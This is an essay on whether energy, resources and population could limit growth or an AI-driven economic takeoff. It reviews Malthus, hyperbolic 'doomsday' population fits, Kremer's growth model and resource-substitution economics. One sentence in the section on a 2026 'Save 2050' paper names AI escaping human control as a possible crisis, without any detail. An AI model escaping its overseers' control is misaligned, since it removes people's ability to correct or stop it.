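# Malthusian limits and accelerating growth: can energy, resources and population bound a technological takeoff?

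## Limits, takeoff and the shapes of growth curves

Human population, economic output and energy use have grown at rising rates for most of recorded history, and people have argued since the eighteenth century about how such growth ends. Economists, demographers, ecologists and physicists have joined the debate, as have artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in recent years. Some of these AI researchers expect machines to make the economy grow many times faster than it does now, which raises the question of whether a shortage of energy, materials or people could prevent such an acceleration or would only slow or delay it.

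Few people dispute the broad record of growth. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the world's population two thousand years ago at about 300 million. It took more than 1,600 years to double. Growing from one billion to two billion took 123 years, ending in 1927, and growing from two billion to four billion took 47. Over the past 75 years, world energy demand has grown six-fold and the world economy 14-fold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

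The dispute is over whether accelerating growth leads to collapse, through exhausted resources or a damaged environment, or to a transition, either to a stable size or to a still faster kind of growth. In 1993 representatives of 58 scientific academies called for zero population growth "within the lifetime of our children". Three years later the economist Julian Simon wrote that almost every measure of human welfare, material and environmental, was improving. Johansen and Sornette cite both, and their own paper shows how little we can infer from a growth curve about what follows. They fitted an accelerating formula to two thousand years of population data, then listed very different possible sequels: a severe recession on a dying planet, a smooth passage to an economy in balance with nature, or a new burst of growth if people settle other planets.

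### Malthus's argument

The pessimists' basic argument comes from *An Essay on The Principle of Population* (1798), by the English cleric Thomas Robert Malthus. He based his rate of unrestrained population growth on the United States, where land and food were plentiful and the population had doubled in 25 years. For food, he granted that Great Britain's farmers could increase annual output every 25 years by an amount equal to the island's entire annual output in his day, though he thought this rate "certainly far beyond the truth".

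If a population of seven million doubles every 25 years, while its food supply starts out sufficient and grows by enough for another seven million people in each period, there will be 14 million people and food for all of them after 25 years. After 50 years there will be 28 million people and food for 21 million, and after a century there will be 112 million people and food for 35 million. Population cannot keep outgrowing food like this, so something has to hold it down. That may be misery, meaning hunger, disease and early death, or it may be restraint, meaning that people who foresee poverty or a loss of rank put off marriage. Malthus believed such restraint nearly always led to vice.

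Malthus expected a repeating cycle rather than one great crash. When population outgrows the food supply, wages fall and food prices rise, so the poor marry later and population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more workers and plough new land. The food supply catches up, and families grow again until food is scarce.

Malthus's argument depends little on his assumption that food production grows linearly. As Goff points out in *Limits to Growth*, any growth in food slower than exponential leads to the same result. Malthus gives the underlying reason in a later edition of the *Essay*: territory is limited, so good land cannot keep doubling, even though a billion people can double as easily as a thousand.

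For most of history the world behaved much as Malthus described. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, reviews evidence from many pre-industrial societies that better technology led in the long run to denser populations, with living standards still close to subsistence. Malthus's premise that population "does invariably increase where there are the means of subsistence" stopped holding when people in the industrial countries, and later in most others, grew richer and had fewer children. This change is called the demographic transition. Galor's explanation is that new technology made schooling more valuable, so parents invested more in each child and had fewer children. Population growth stopped absorbing the gains from technology, and world income per person has risen fourteen-fold in two centuries.

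Malthus's premise about food has held up better than its reputation suggests. If both of his rules had started to run in 1961, food would have grown 3.5-fold by 2023 and population 5.6-fold. In fact, cereal production grew 3.5-fold and population 2.6-fold, according to Our World in Data's *Global cereal production has grown much faster than population*. The match on food is partly luck, since another starting year would give a different number. But the population rule overestimates growth by a factor of two. Famine does not explain the difference, since famine deaths in recent decades are a tiny fraction of those in earlier eras, according to Our World in Data's *Does population growth lead to hunger and famine*.

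Farmers have raised yields far more than anyone in 1798 had reason to expect. Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger* shows that English cereal yields stood at about 0.6 tonnes per hectare for centuries and are now roughly ten times that. But a tenfold gain keeps up with only 3.3 doublings of the population, or 83 years of growth at Malthus's unchecked rate. Without the fall in births, better farming would only have delayed the food shortage.

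Goff suggests that Malthus might have claimed today's low birth rates as vindication, since he classed departures from early marriage and family life as vice. Malthus would still have had to concede the main point, because he expected restraint to come from fear of want, and modern restraint came with prosperity. But the premise that failed was about parents, so its failure doesn't reassure us about growth in energy use or in a population of robots that build robots.

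### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Here x₀ is the starting size and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant and roughly equals 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so it is about 35 years at 2% a year.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. The simplest case is

x(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If T is 50 years away, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and an endless series of doublings fits into the half-century. At T the formula gives an infinite value, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No real population gets there, so the formula must stop describing the world at some earlier date. The best-known example is a "doomsday" formula of 1960 that put the singularity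 in November 2026. Johansen and Sornette treat such a date as the sign of a coming change of regime, which friction and the finite size of the Earth will smooth out.

Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at K, the carrying capacity, which is the largest population or economy that the available resources and technology can sustain.

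All three curves in the table start at size 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The hyperbolic curve has its singularity at year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.0 | 2.48 |
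| 100 | 7.39 | none | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.6 | none | 9.04 |

After ten years the curves lie within 3% of one another, and historical population estimates are rarely that accurate. The hyperbolic curve soon rises well above the other two. The exponential and logistic curves still differ by less than 5% after 40 years, although the logistic will level off at 10 and the exponential will grow without end. The bell-shaped curve that the geologist M. King Hubbert used for oil production in 1956 also looks exponential at first, but it ends in decline.

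The logistic and hyperbolic curves can both come from a single equation. Johansen and Sornette start from a population p that grows in proportion to p(K − p), its size times the room left below the carrying capacity K. Growth is logistic if K is fixed, but becomes hyperbolic if K rises faster than p because people keep finding new ways to support more people. Much of the disagreement between the collapse and transition readings is therefore about whether invention can keep raising K.

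Growth toward a fixed carrying capacity, K, can also end abruptly. *The Invisible Cliff* models farmers who settle an island or a valley with land to spare. Their numbers grow exponentially through a long period of plenty, which gives way quickly to hunger when the land fills up. A population that responds too late to shortage can also overshoot, growing past the carrying capacity and then declining. The collapses in World3, the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, are of this kind.

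### Stocks, flows and the terawatt

Some resources are stocks and some are flows. A stock, such as oil, is a fixed total that shrinks with use. A flow, such as sunlight, arrives at a fixed rate. Using sunlight this year doesn't reduce next year's supply, but we can't use more in a year than arrives in that year.

People often describe a stock of a resource by the number of years it would last at the present rate of use, but that number is misleading if use grows. A hundred years' supply lasts about 55 years if use grows at 2% a year. A stock five times larger would last about 120 years at the same growth rate. If use doubles every year, the hundred years' supply runs out in under seven years. The size of a stock is uncertain, because published reserves usually cover only the deposits that companies know of and can extract at a profit, and both knowledge and prices change.

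Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and one watt is one joule per second. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Sustained for a year, it supplies about 31.5 exajoules, where an exajoule is a billion billion joules. The Energy Institute puts world energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or about 19 TW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 655 exajoules, or nearly 21 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). For most arguments about limits, 20 TW is accurate enough. That is about 2,500 watts per person. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, a thousandth of a terawatt, uses 1/20,000 of the world total.

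World energy use is not accelerating. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that it grew by 1.3% in 2025, slightly below the average of the previous decade. At that pace it would double in about 54 years. Growth averaged about 2.4% a year over the past 75 years.

### Takeoff, and three ways to bound it

A technological takeoff is a lasting jump in the rate of technical or economic growth to many times its present level. The kind now under debate would come from AI and robots that can do most human work, including research and building more robots. Growing 14-fold in 75 years means growing about 3.6% a year, or doubling every 20 years. In a takeoff, the economy might double every year or two.

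A technological takeoff may have precedents. Johansen and Sornette report that the economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of world output with three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, and found that each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would have the economy doubling about every ten weeks. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, but they show that a takeoff could be a single step from one steady growth rate to a much higher one, rather than a hyperbolic curve.

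A constraint can bound a takeoff by capping the final size of the economy. Suppose the cap is 100 times the present size, a limit that waste heat from energy use might set. Reaching it takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 230 years at 2% annual growth but under seven years if the economy doubles yearly. Raising the cap to 1,000 times the present size adds only 3.3 doublings, so in a fast takeoff even a large error in estimating the cap shifts the end date by just a few years. A cap of 100 times also leaves room for far more growth than the past 75 years have brought. A cap on size could rule out a takeoff only if it were close to the economy's present size.

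A speed limit caps the rate of growth. If an automated factory complex needs two years to build a copy of itself, this kind of industry cannot double faster than every two years, or about 41% a year, however much ore and sunlight it has. That limit rules out the ten-week doubling, but it would still permit a takeoff, because 41% is more than eleven times the present growth rate.

A delay changes only the date of a takeoff. Suppose a shortage of power lines holds back the first automated factories by five years, after which output doubles yearly, as it would have without the shortage. While growth lasts, output on any given day is 1/32 of what it would have been, but it reaches the same ceiling at the same speed, five years late.

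A single material, such as copper, can impose all of these bounds. The ore in the Earth's crust limits how much copper people can ever have in use, the pace at which mining companies can expand limits how fast anything that needs copper can grow, and the years it takes to open a new mine delay anyone waiting for the metal. So we cannot infer that growth will be slow from an estimate of the ore in the ground, or that it will stop early from a long wait for new mines.

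## Curves fitted to long records of population and output

Since 1960 researchers have fitted many formulas to long records of population and output. Several end in a finite-time singularity, at dates from 2016 to 2084. The most famous date, 13 November 2026, has now passed, so we can compare the formula that predicted it with what happened.

### The doomsday formula

Crowding slows the growth of most species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed that humans differ because they communicate. More people can form larger coalitions against nature, so a larger population may grow faster. If the percentage growth rate of a population N rises in proportion to N^(1/k), the result is

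N = C / (T − t)^k

where t is the date in years and C, T and k are constants. With k equal to 1 this is the simple hyperbola, and T is the date of the singularity.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy another. These constants fitted the estimates best:

- T = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- C = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

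The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and points to the error margin of five and a half years.

The table compares the formula with the real population, in billions.

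| Date | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The 2020 count comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, and the latest from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). For three decades the real population was larger than the formula predicted, by half a billion people in 1974. The formula's figure overtook it in the mid-1990s, and the gap then widened quickly. By 2020 the formula implied growth of 14% a year, while the real rate was about 1%. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that under the formula the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. The forecast is too high even allowing for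 its error margin. Moving the singularity to 2032 and keeping the other constants still gives about 15 billion people in 2020.

Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula makes none, but the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster meant the date as a tongue-in-cheek argument for such control. Time's news report of the period, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, said the forecast assumed no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited supply of food.

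The 1960 paper does not clearly support the collapse reading. Von Foerster and colleagues took the smoothness of the curve as evidence that technology had always kept pace with population, through several technological revolutions, and expected it to do so for at least three more generations. They agreed with the optimists about food, and joked that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

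To support the date, they also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the population estimates of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This convergence shows only that the record up to 1958 stayed close to a single hyperbola. It did not indicate that the population would leave the curve within about 35 years.

### A singularity near 2052

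Johansen and Sornette had four more decades of data. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. Their simplest formula was

p(t) = A + B · (T − t)^z

where p is the population or index and A, B, T and z are constants. A negative z makes p infinite at T. For population the best fit had z at about −1.9 and T at 2078. The Dow gave 2068 and the Standard & Poor's index 2067.

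They then added a wave whose cycles shorten as T approaches:

p(t) = A + B · (T − t)^z + C · (T − t)^z · cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)

For population, each cycle was a little over a third as long as the last. Adding the wave cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved T to 2056, although a second solution gave 2079. To test how stable the date was, they refitted the formula to eight versions of the data, dropping some of the earliest or latest points. Seven versions gave dates within ten years of 2052. They left the eighth out of the range because it disagreed with the others, and it was the only version that ended in 1970, before population growth began to slow.

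The agreement of population, output and share prices on about the same date, which they found remarkable, is weaker than it looks. They never estimated the date from the world output data. They set it to 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, and the formula fitted quite well each time. They also fitted the logarithm of output but population itself, so the shared date comes from two different kinds of curve. The long records of population and output are not independent either, because total output was roughly proportional to population while most people lived near subsistence.

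Their stock market forecast allows a cleaner test. For the Dow they used a more elaborate formula with nine adjustable constants, fitted to about 2,500 monthly values. They rejected most solutions because the constants fell outside ranges they had set in advance, based partly on earlier work on crashes. The best of the five remaining solutions had a singularity in 2053. In that solution, the Dow rose from about 11,000 in early 2000 to between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the later part of the forecast with a "hand-full of salt".

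The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000. The first target was therefore only a few years early, but steady growth of 6.5% a year would also have reached it on time. Rising from there to 100,000 by 2026 would have required growth of about 15% a year, and that acceleration did not happen.

Population growth had peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970 and was already slowing when Johansen and Sornette wrote. They interpret this apparent refutation of a singularity as the start of the smoothing, or "rounding-off", that they expect. They compare it to a coin spinning on a table, which turns faster and faster as it settles until friction stops it. The slowdown began about 80 years before the date they predict for the singularity, or 4% of the two-thousand-year record, so they take it as a sign that humanity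 has entered the transition.

This makes the thesis very hard to test. Continued acceleration would have confirmed that a singularity was approaching, but the slowdown that happened instead is treated as the singularity's rounded edge. New inventions can't count against the thesis either, because it includes innovation as a cause of the acceleration. About the only outcome it rules out is growth that settles at a steady rate and continues past the 2060s with no great change in how people live.

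Their three closing scenarios are just as broad, and the fitted constants give no reason to favour any of them. In the gloomy one, recession brings terrorism, and wealthy communities retreat into fortresses. The ecological one starts from trends of the 1990s, when wind power grew 26% a year and solar power 17%, while coal and oil grew less than 2%. It ends in a society that values knowledge over material wealth, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. In the third, growth on other planets leads to a new singularity, probably centuries away.

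### Steps, random shocks and S-curves

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits three exponentials to the same estimates of world output, with doubling times of about 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry, though measured world output has doubled only about every 20 years since 1950. Each mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over, and Hanson took this as a weak hint that a new mode might appear within a century. Johansen and Sornette report that he also plotted the data against the time left until 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, as a hyperbola would give, with wobbles at the transitions. The same data therefore fit both a series of exponentials and a hyperbola, but only the hyperbola implies a date for a singularity.

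David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) adds chance. In his model the economy tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks can speed it up or hold it back, so the model gives a range of dates for infinite output. When it was fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, the median date was 2047. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model would predict from the earlier data. The shocks help the forecast reflect its uncertainty, but it still depends mainly on the assumption that the link between size and growth will stay as it was.

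Victor Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population curve with data up to 2023 in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2024). He found slow, nearly exponential growth at first, then a gradual acceleration, and a true hyperbola only from about 1700, which he links to the use of fossil fuels. That hyperbola points to 2030, close to von Foerster's date. In this century the population has fallen away from it, so Yakovenko changed the formula to

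N = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

With τ at 32 years, the singularity becomes a rounded peak in 2030. This is a much bolder claim than a transition around 2052, and recent population growth already counts against it. Under the formula, the population can grow by only about 2.4% between 2023 and 2030. Bellina and colleagues put the increase between 2020 and 2023 at about 75 million people a year, and at that pace the population would grow by 2.4% in less than three years.

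The physicist Theodore Modis expects neither a singularity nor another step up. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2013), he argued that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. He also saw signs that some important curves had begun to flatten. For example, he thought that growth in the number of internet users had ended, at least for the time being. The number has more than doubled since. Modis may well be right that every curve levels off eventually, but we cannot work out from this general rule whether the ceiling is twice the present level or a thousand times.

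David LePoire, who studies the history of the universe and humanity as a single process, describes that history as a nested series of logistic (S-shaped) transitions in energy use and organisation. One S-curve can level off while the next begins, so growth that looks accelerating over ten thousand years may look stalled over fifty. The present slowdown fits this account easily, but we would need other evidence to tell whether another S-curve is coming.

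### How firmly the data fix a date

The long records contain less information than their length suggests. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while the United Nations series that Johansen and Sornette used starts at about 300 million. The average error of 7% therefore measures only the formula's fit to the estimates available in 1960. Johansen and Sornette warn that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. A smooth formula can fit such figures well partly because other researchers have already smoothed them.

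The ancient figures have little effect on their own fit. With the constants they report, the simple formula gives little more than ten million people for the year 0, about a thirtieth of the number in their data. This large a mismatch is possible because the fitting method minimises errors in the number of people. An error of 290 million counts the same in the year 0 as in 1998, when the population was about 20 times larger. So the last few centuries largely determine the date, even though the curve seems to rest on two thousand years of data.

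Bellina and colleagues show how much the predicted date of a singularity depends on the data. They fitted a hyperbola to population from 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in 2084. World output from 700 to 2018 gave 2048. They also fitted two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation. One, with 27 events from the first stars to the internet, gave 2058. The other, with 20 events from the origin of life to the fall of the Soviet bloc, gave 2016, a date already past, which they attribute to where they ended the data. Whoever compiles such a list must also choose which events to include and decide, for instance, whether the inventions of the wheel and of writing count as one milestone or two.

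For population, the date has moved as the record has grown:

| Fit | Last data | Singularity | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1958 | 2027 | 69 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with wave | 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple | 1998 | 2078 | 80 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 2020 | 2084 | 64 |

The predicted singularity has stayed roughly 60 to 80 years away for more than six decades. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. In a hyperbola C / (T − t), the proportional growth rate is 1 / (T − t), so a population growing at 1.5% a year is about 67 years from its singularity. World population has grown 1% to 2% a year for most of the period since 1950, so a simple hyperbola fitted closely to recent data gives a date 50 to 100 years ahead, whether or not growth is still accelerating.

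The stated margins of error measure how tightly the data constrain a formula's constants if the formula is right, and leave out the chance that it is wrong. Bellina and colleagues give their population date a margin of 0.6 years, but that date is 57 years later than the one published in 1960.

Current growth is already slower than the fitted curves imply. The population curve implies an increase of about 120 million people a year, which the paper describes as consistent with the actual 75 million. The paper also calculates output growth of about 3.6% a year after 2018 and compares it with an actual 3%, but the calculation omits a factor of two. The fitted output curve rises with the inverse square of the time remaining, so with 28 years left it implies growth of more than 7% a year.

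They also argue that the singularity is partly an artefact of treating time as continuous. If the population N grows in yearly steps, each adding an amount proportional to N², it stays finite in every year. This is mathematically correct, but once the steps become large, the number of digits in N roughly doubles every year, which is just as impossible on a finite planet. Their more useful result is that the models contain no outside limits, so the date of the singularity does not indicate when resources, or anything else, will slow growth.

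### Collapse or transition

In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rely less on fitted dates and argue that three crises may arrive in the same period: AI that escapes human control, runaway economic growth in cities, and environmental tipping points. The economic part builds on work by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and others, who found that a city's output and innovation grow more than in proportion to its population. If the extra output speeds up the city's growth, the result is a finite-time singularity. A new technology can postpone it, but growth then accelerates again, and the next technology has to come sooner. More output also requires more energy and materials, which links growth in cities to the environment.

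Zhang and colleagues call the coincidence of the AI and economic crises plausible but not established, and their argument supports little more than that. A shared cause could bring the crises close together without making them simultaneous. They also leave the outcome open. Civilisation might expand into space, which they think could prove too slow and difficult, or it might stop accelerating and learn to maintain the conditions for its own survival. Like the peoplo-stat of 1960, their proposal relies on deliberate control. A worldwide system would combine forecasts by people and AI so that societies could see the possible futures and change course.

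The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Modis draw opposite conclusions from the list of 27 milestones, which Bellina and colleagues call the Modis-Kurzweil series. Kurzweil sees a coming technological transformation in it, while Modis expects a slowdown. Agreeing on a mechanism wouldn't settle the matter, because the same mechanism can produce different curves. Bellina and colleagues explain growth by the combination of existing things, such as tools, ideas or people. This gives a hyperbola for population, but plain exponential growth for US patents, where the number of technology categories that inventors can combine rose only steadily until about 1980.

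A deeper problem is that the total population on a given date can't be used to tell what is about to change it. Collapse depends on whether farmland, fuel or a stable climate is running out, a peaceful levelling-off on how many children people want, and a faster mode of growth on whether machines can take over work that now needs people. A population curve records the combined effect of these causes only after they have acted. In 1990 the doomsday formula was still within about 6% of the real population, although birth rates were already falling. The count that year would have been the same if harvests had been about to fail.

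## Growth models with people, ideas and a fixed resource

The doomsday formula fitted past population growth but had no economic theory to explain it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one by combining Malthus's view of population with a simple account of invention. Economists have since used similar models to study what happens when a resource is fixed, and when machines replace human labor.

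### Why more people meant faster growth

Suppose output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land. With land set to one,

Y = A · p^α

The exponent α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is A · p^(α−1), so it rises with technology, A, and falls with population, p.

From Malthus, Kremer takes the assumption that population grows when income is above a subsistence level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. If population adjusts quickly, income stays at subsistence, and the number of people is whatever the technology can support:

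p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α at 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology raises the population by about 3%.

The other assumption is about ideas, which, unlike a loaf of bread, any number of people can use at once. Inventing a plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a billion. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them. The percentage growth rate of technology is then g · p, where g is research productivity per person and p is population.

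Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to p. The number of people added each year is therefore proportional to the square of the population:

dp/dt = (g / (1−α)) · p²

The solution is the hyperbola p = C / (T − t), where C = (1−α)/g. Land is fixed in this model, yet population growth accelerates to a singularity at time T. So a fixed resource isn't enough by itself to stop growth from accelerating.

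### Evidence from world population and isolated regions

Kremer compared the size of the world population with its growth rate over 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line gave almost no growth at a population of zero, as the model predicts. Population growth began accelerating long before modern industry. It averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Three other sets of population estimates also showed growth rising with population.

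This is largely the doomsday formula in another form. If the annual growth rate rises by half a percentage point for each billion people, a population of three billion in 1960 reaches a singularity in about 2027. The test also relies on similarly uncertain ancient figures, and a link between two rising series does not show which caused the other.

Kremer ruled out the alternative that technology speeds up its own growth regardless of the number of people. To fit the long historical record, a doubling of technology would have to make it grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything close to that.

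A natural experiment comes closer to testing the cause. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. The model predicts that regions with more land, and so more people, would advance faster. In 1500 the ranking by technology matched the ranking by area:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
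|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerangs and spear-throwers of the mainland. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 24.

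One in 24 is suggestive, but four regions is a very small sample, and large landmasses have other advantages, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the actual densities less well than their ranking. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to make the effect of population about six times as strong as in the world data. Even then, the model predicted only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas.

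### Why the acceleration ended

In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to income. While technology improved slowly, population kept pace and income stayed near subsistence. As inventions came faster, population could no longer keep up and people grew richer. Above a certain income, families have fewer children (the demographic transition), so population growth peaks and then declines. Kremer attributes the decline to prosperity rather than to overcrowding or environmental collapse. Population growth had already peaked when he wrote, so the model explains the slowdown after the fact.

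What happens to technology afterwards depends on whether ideas become harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed that the percentage growth rate of technology is

g · p / A^(1−φ)

with φ below one. As A rises, it takes more and more researchers to achieve the same percentage improvement. In the long run technology can then grow steadily only if the population does. With a constant population it keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

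In this theory, growth accelerated because more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop broke when extra output stopped leading to extra people, which did not require a shortage. The theory cannot rule out a later shortage because, as Kremer acknowledges, the model contains no exhaustible resources and no final limit to technology.

### Substitution and the height of a ceiling

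Whether a fixed resource caps output depends on how well other inputs can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to machinery, firms cut the energy they use per machine by about 5%.

Let K be capital, such as machines and buildings, and R the yearly flow of the resource. A production function with constant elasticity is

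Y = [(1 − a) · K^ρ + a · R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output is a kind of weighted average of capital and the resource, with weight a on the resource. The lower the elasticity, the more the scarcer input determines output. If K, R and Y all start at 1, a is also the share of income that initially goes to the resource's owners.

Take a resource weight of 5% and an elasticity of 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and

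Y = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/R)

As capital grows without limit, 0.95/K approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of R/0.05, or 20 times the resource flow. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^0.95 · R^0.05, which has no ceiling. The table holds R at 1.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Resource's share of income, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
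| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 79 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 708 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% | no limit |

After capital has doubled, the two outputs still differ by less than 2%, although only one economy is heading for a ceiling. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned about this in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by Smith. Replacing a resource may be easy now and very hard once little of it is left, or the other way round if scarcity leads people to a completely different technology. The elasticity that matters for limits is the one under extreme scarcity, which nobody has observed.

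The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to the elasticity. For a resource weight of 5%, it is 2.7 times the resource flow if σ is 0.25, which would stop a takeoff almost at once. It rises to 20 times if σ is 0.5, 400 times if σ is two-thirds and 160,000 times if σ is 0.8, at which point it would have little practical effect on a takeoff.

With an elasticity of 1, growth slows as capital accumulates, because each machine has less of the resource to work with. The slowdown is very gradual if the resource's weight is small. Suppose investment at first adds 50% a year to the capital stock and 5% of the stock wears out each year, so capital grows by 45% a year. The growth rate is still 30% after capital has grown a thousandfold, and 20% after it has grown a millionfold. Growth would stop only when capital had increased by a factor of 10²⁰.

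Resource-saving technology raises the ceiling. If people learn to get Z times as much use from each unit of the resource, Z · R replaces R in the formula, and the ceiling in the example becomes 20 · Z · R. Doubling energy efficiency would raise it from 20 to 40. If efficiency improves by 2% a year, the ceiling rises by 2% a year, and an economy with abundant capital can grow at that rate but no faster. If physics sets a maximum for Z, the economy again has a fixed ceiling, though a higher one than before.

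### Resources that run out

So far R has been a steady flow, like sunlight. A stock such as oil is a harder case, because its use must eventually fall towards zero. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, observes that debate about limits centred on land in Malthus's day and had more recently turned to oil. Robert Solow published a paper the same year on how an economy could live on a finite stock, as did Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal jointly.

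Stiglitz listed three forces that can offset a resource shortage: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and gains from producing on a larger scale. With capital alone, a constant population and no new technology, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource. If it is above 1, the economy can eventually do without the resource. If it is below 1, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit, so a finite stock can produce only a finite total, and consumption must eventually fall towards zero.

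At an elasticity of exactly 1, production always needs some of the resource, but people can keep consumption constant forever if capital's share of income is larger than the resource's. Suppose capital's share is 30% and the resource's is 5%. If people invest the same amount every year, capital (K) rises steadily, and output can stay constant while resource use falls in proportion to K^(−6). When capital has doubled, resource use is 1/64 of its original level. If capital starts at three times yearly output and investment is 5% of output, this doubling takes 60 years. Total resource use over the whole future is then 12 times the first year's use, so a stock that would last 12 years at the initial rate of use is enough to sustain output forever.

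Dasgupta and Heal showed that even when consumption could be sustained, people who give less weight to welfare the further off it is may judge it best to let consumption decline towards zero. Groth and Schou (2002) point out that growth in Stiglitz's model depends on technical progress from outside the model, so the model cannot explain whether that progress will continue.

The ecological economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly rejected this whole approach. The foreword to the volume edited by Smith summarises their view that physical laws make natural resources essential, so economists must substantially change their models. They argued that energy has no substitute. People build machines from materials and run them on energy, so more capital usually requires more resources. The imagined economy with a 12-year supply illustrates the problem, because after 540 years it has ten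 times as many machines and runs them on a millionth of the original energy.

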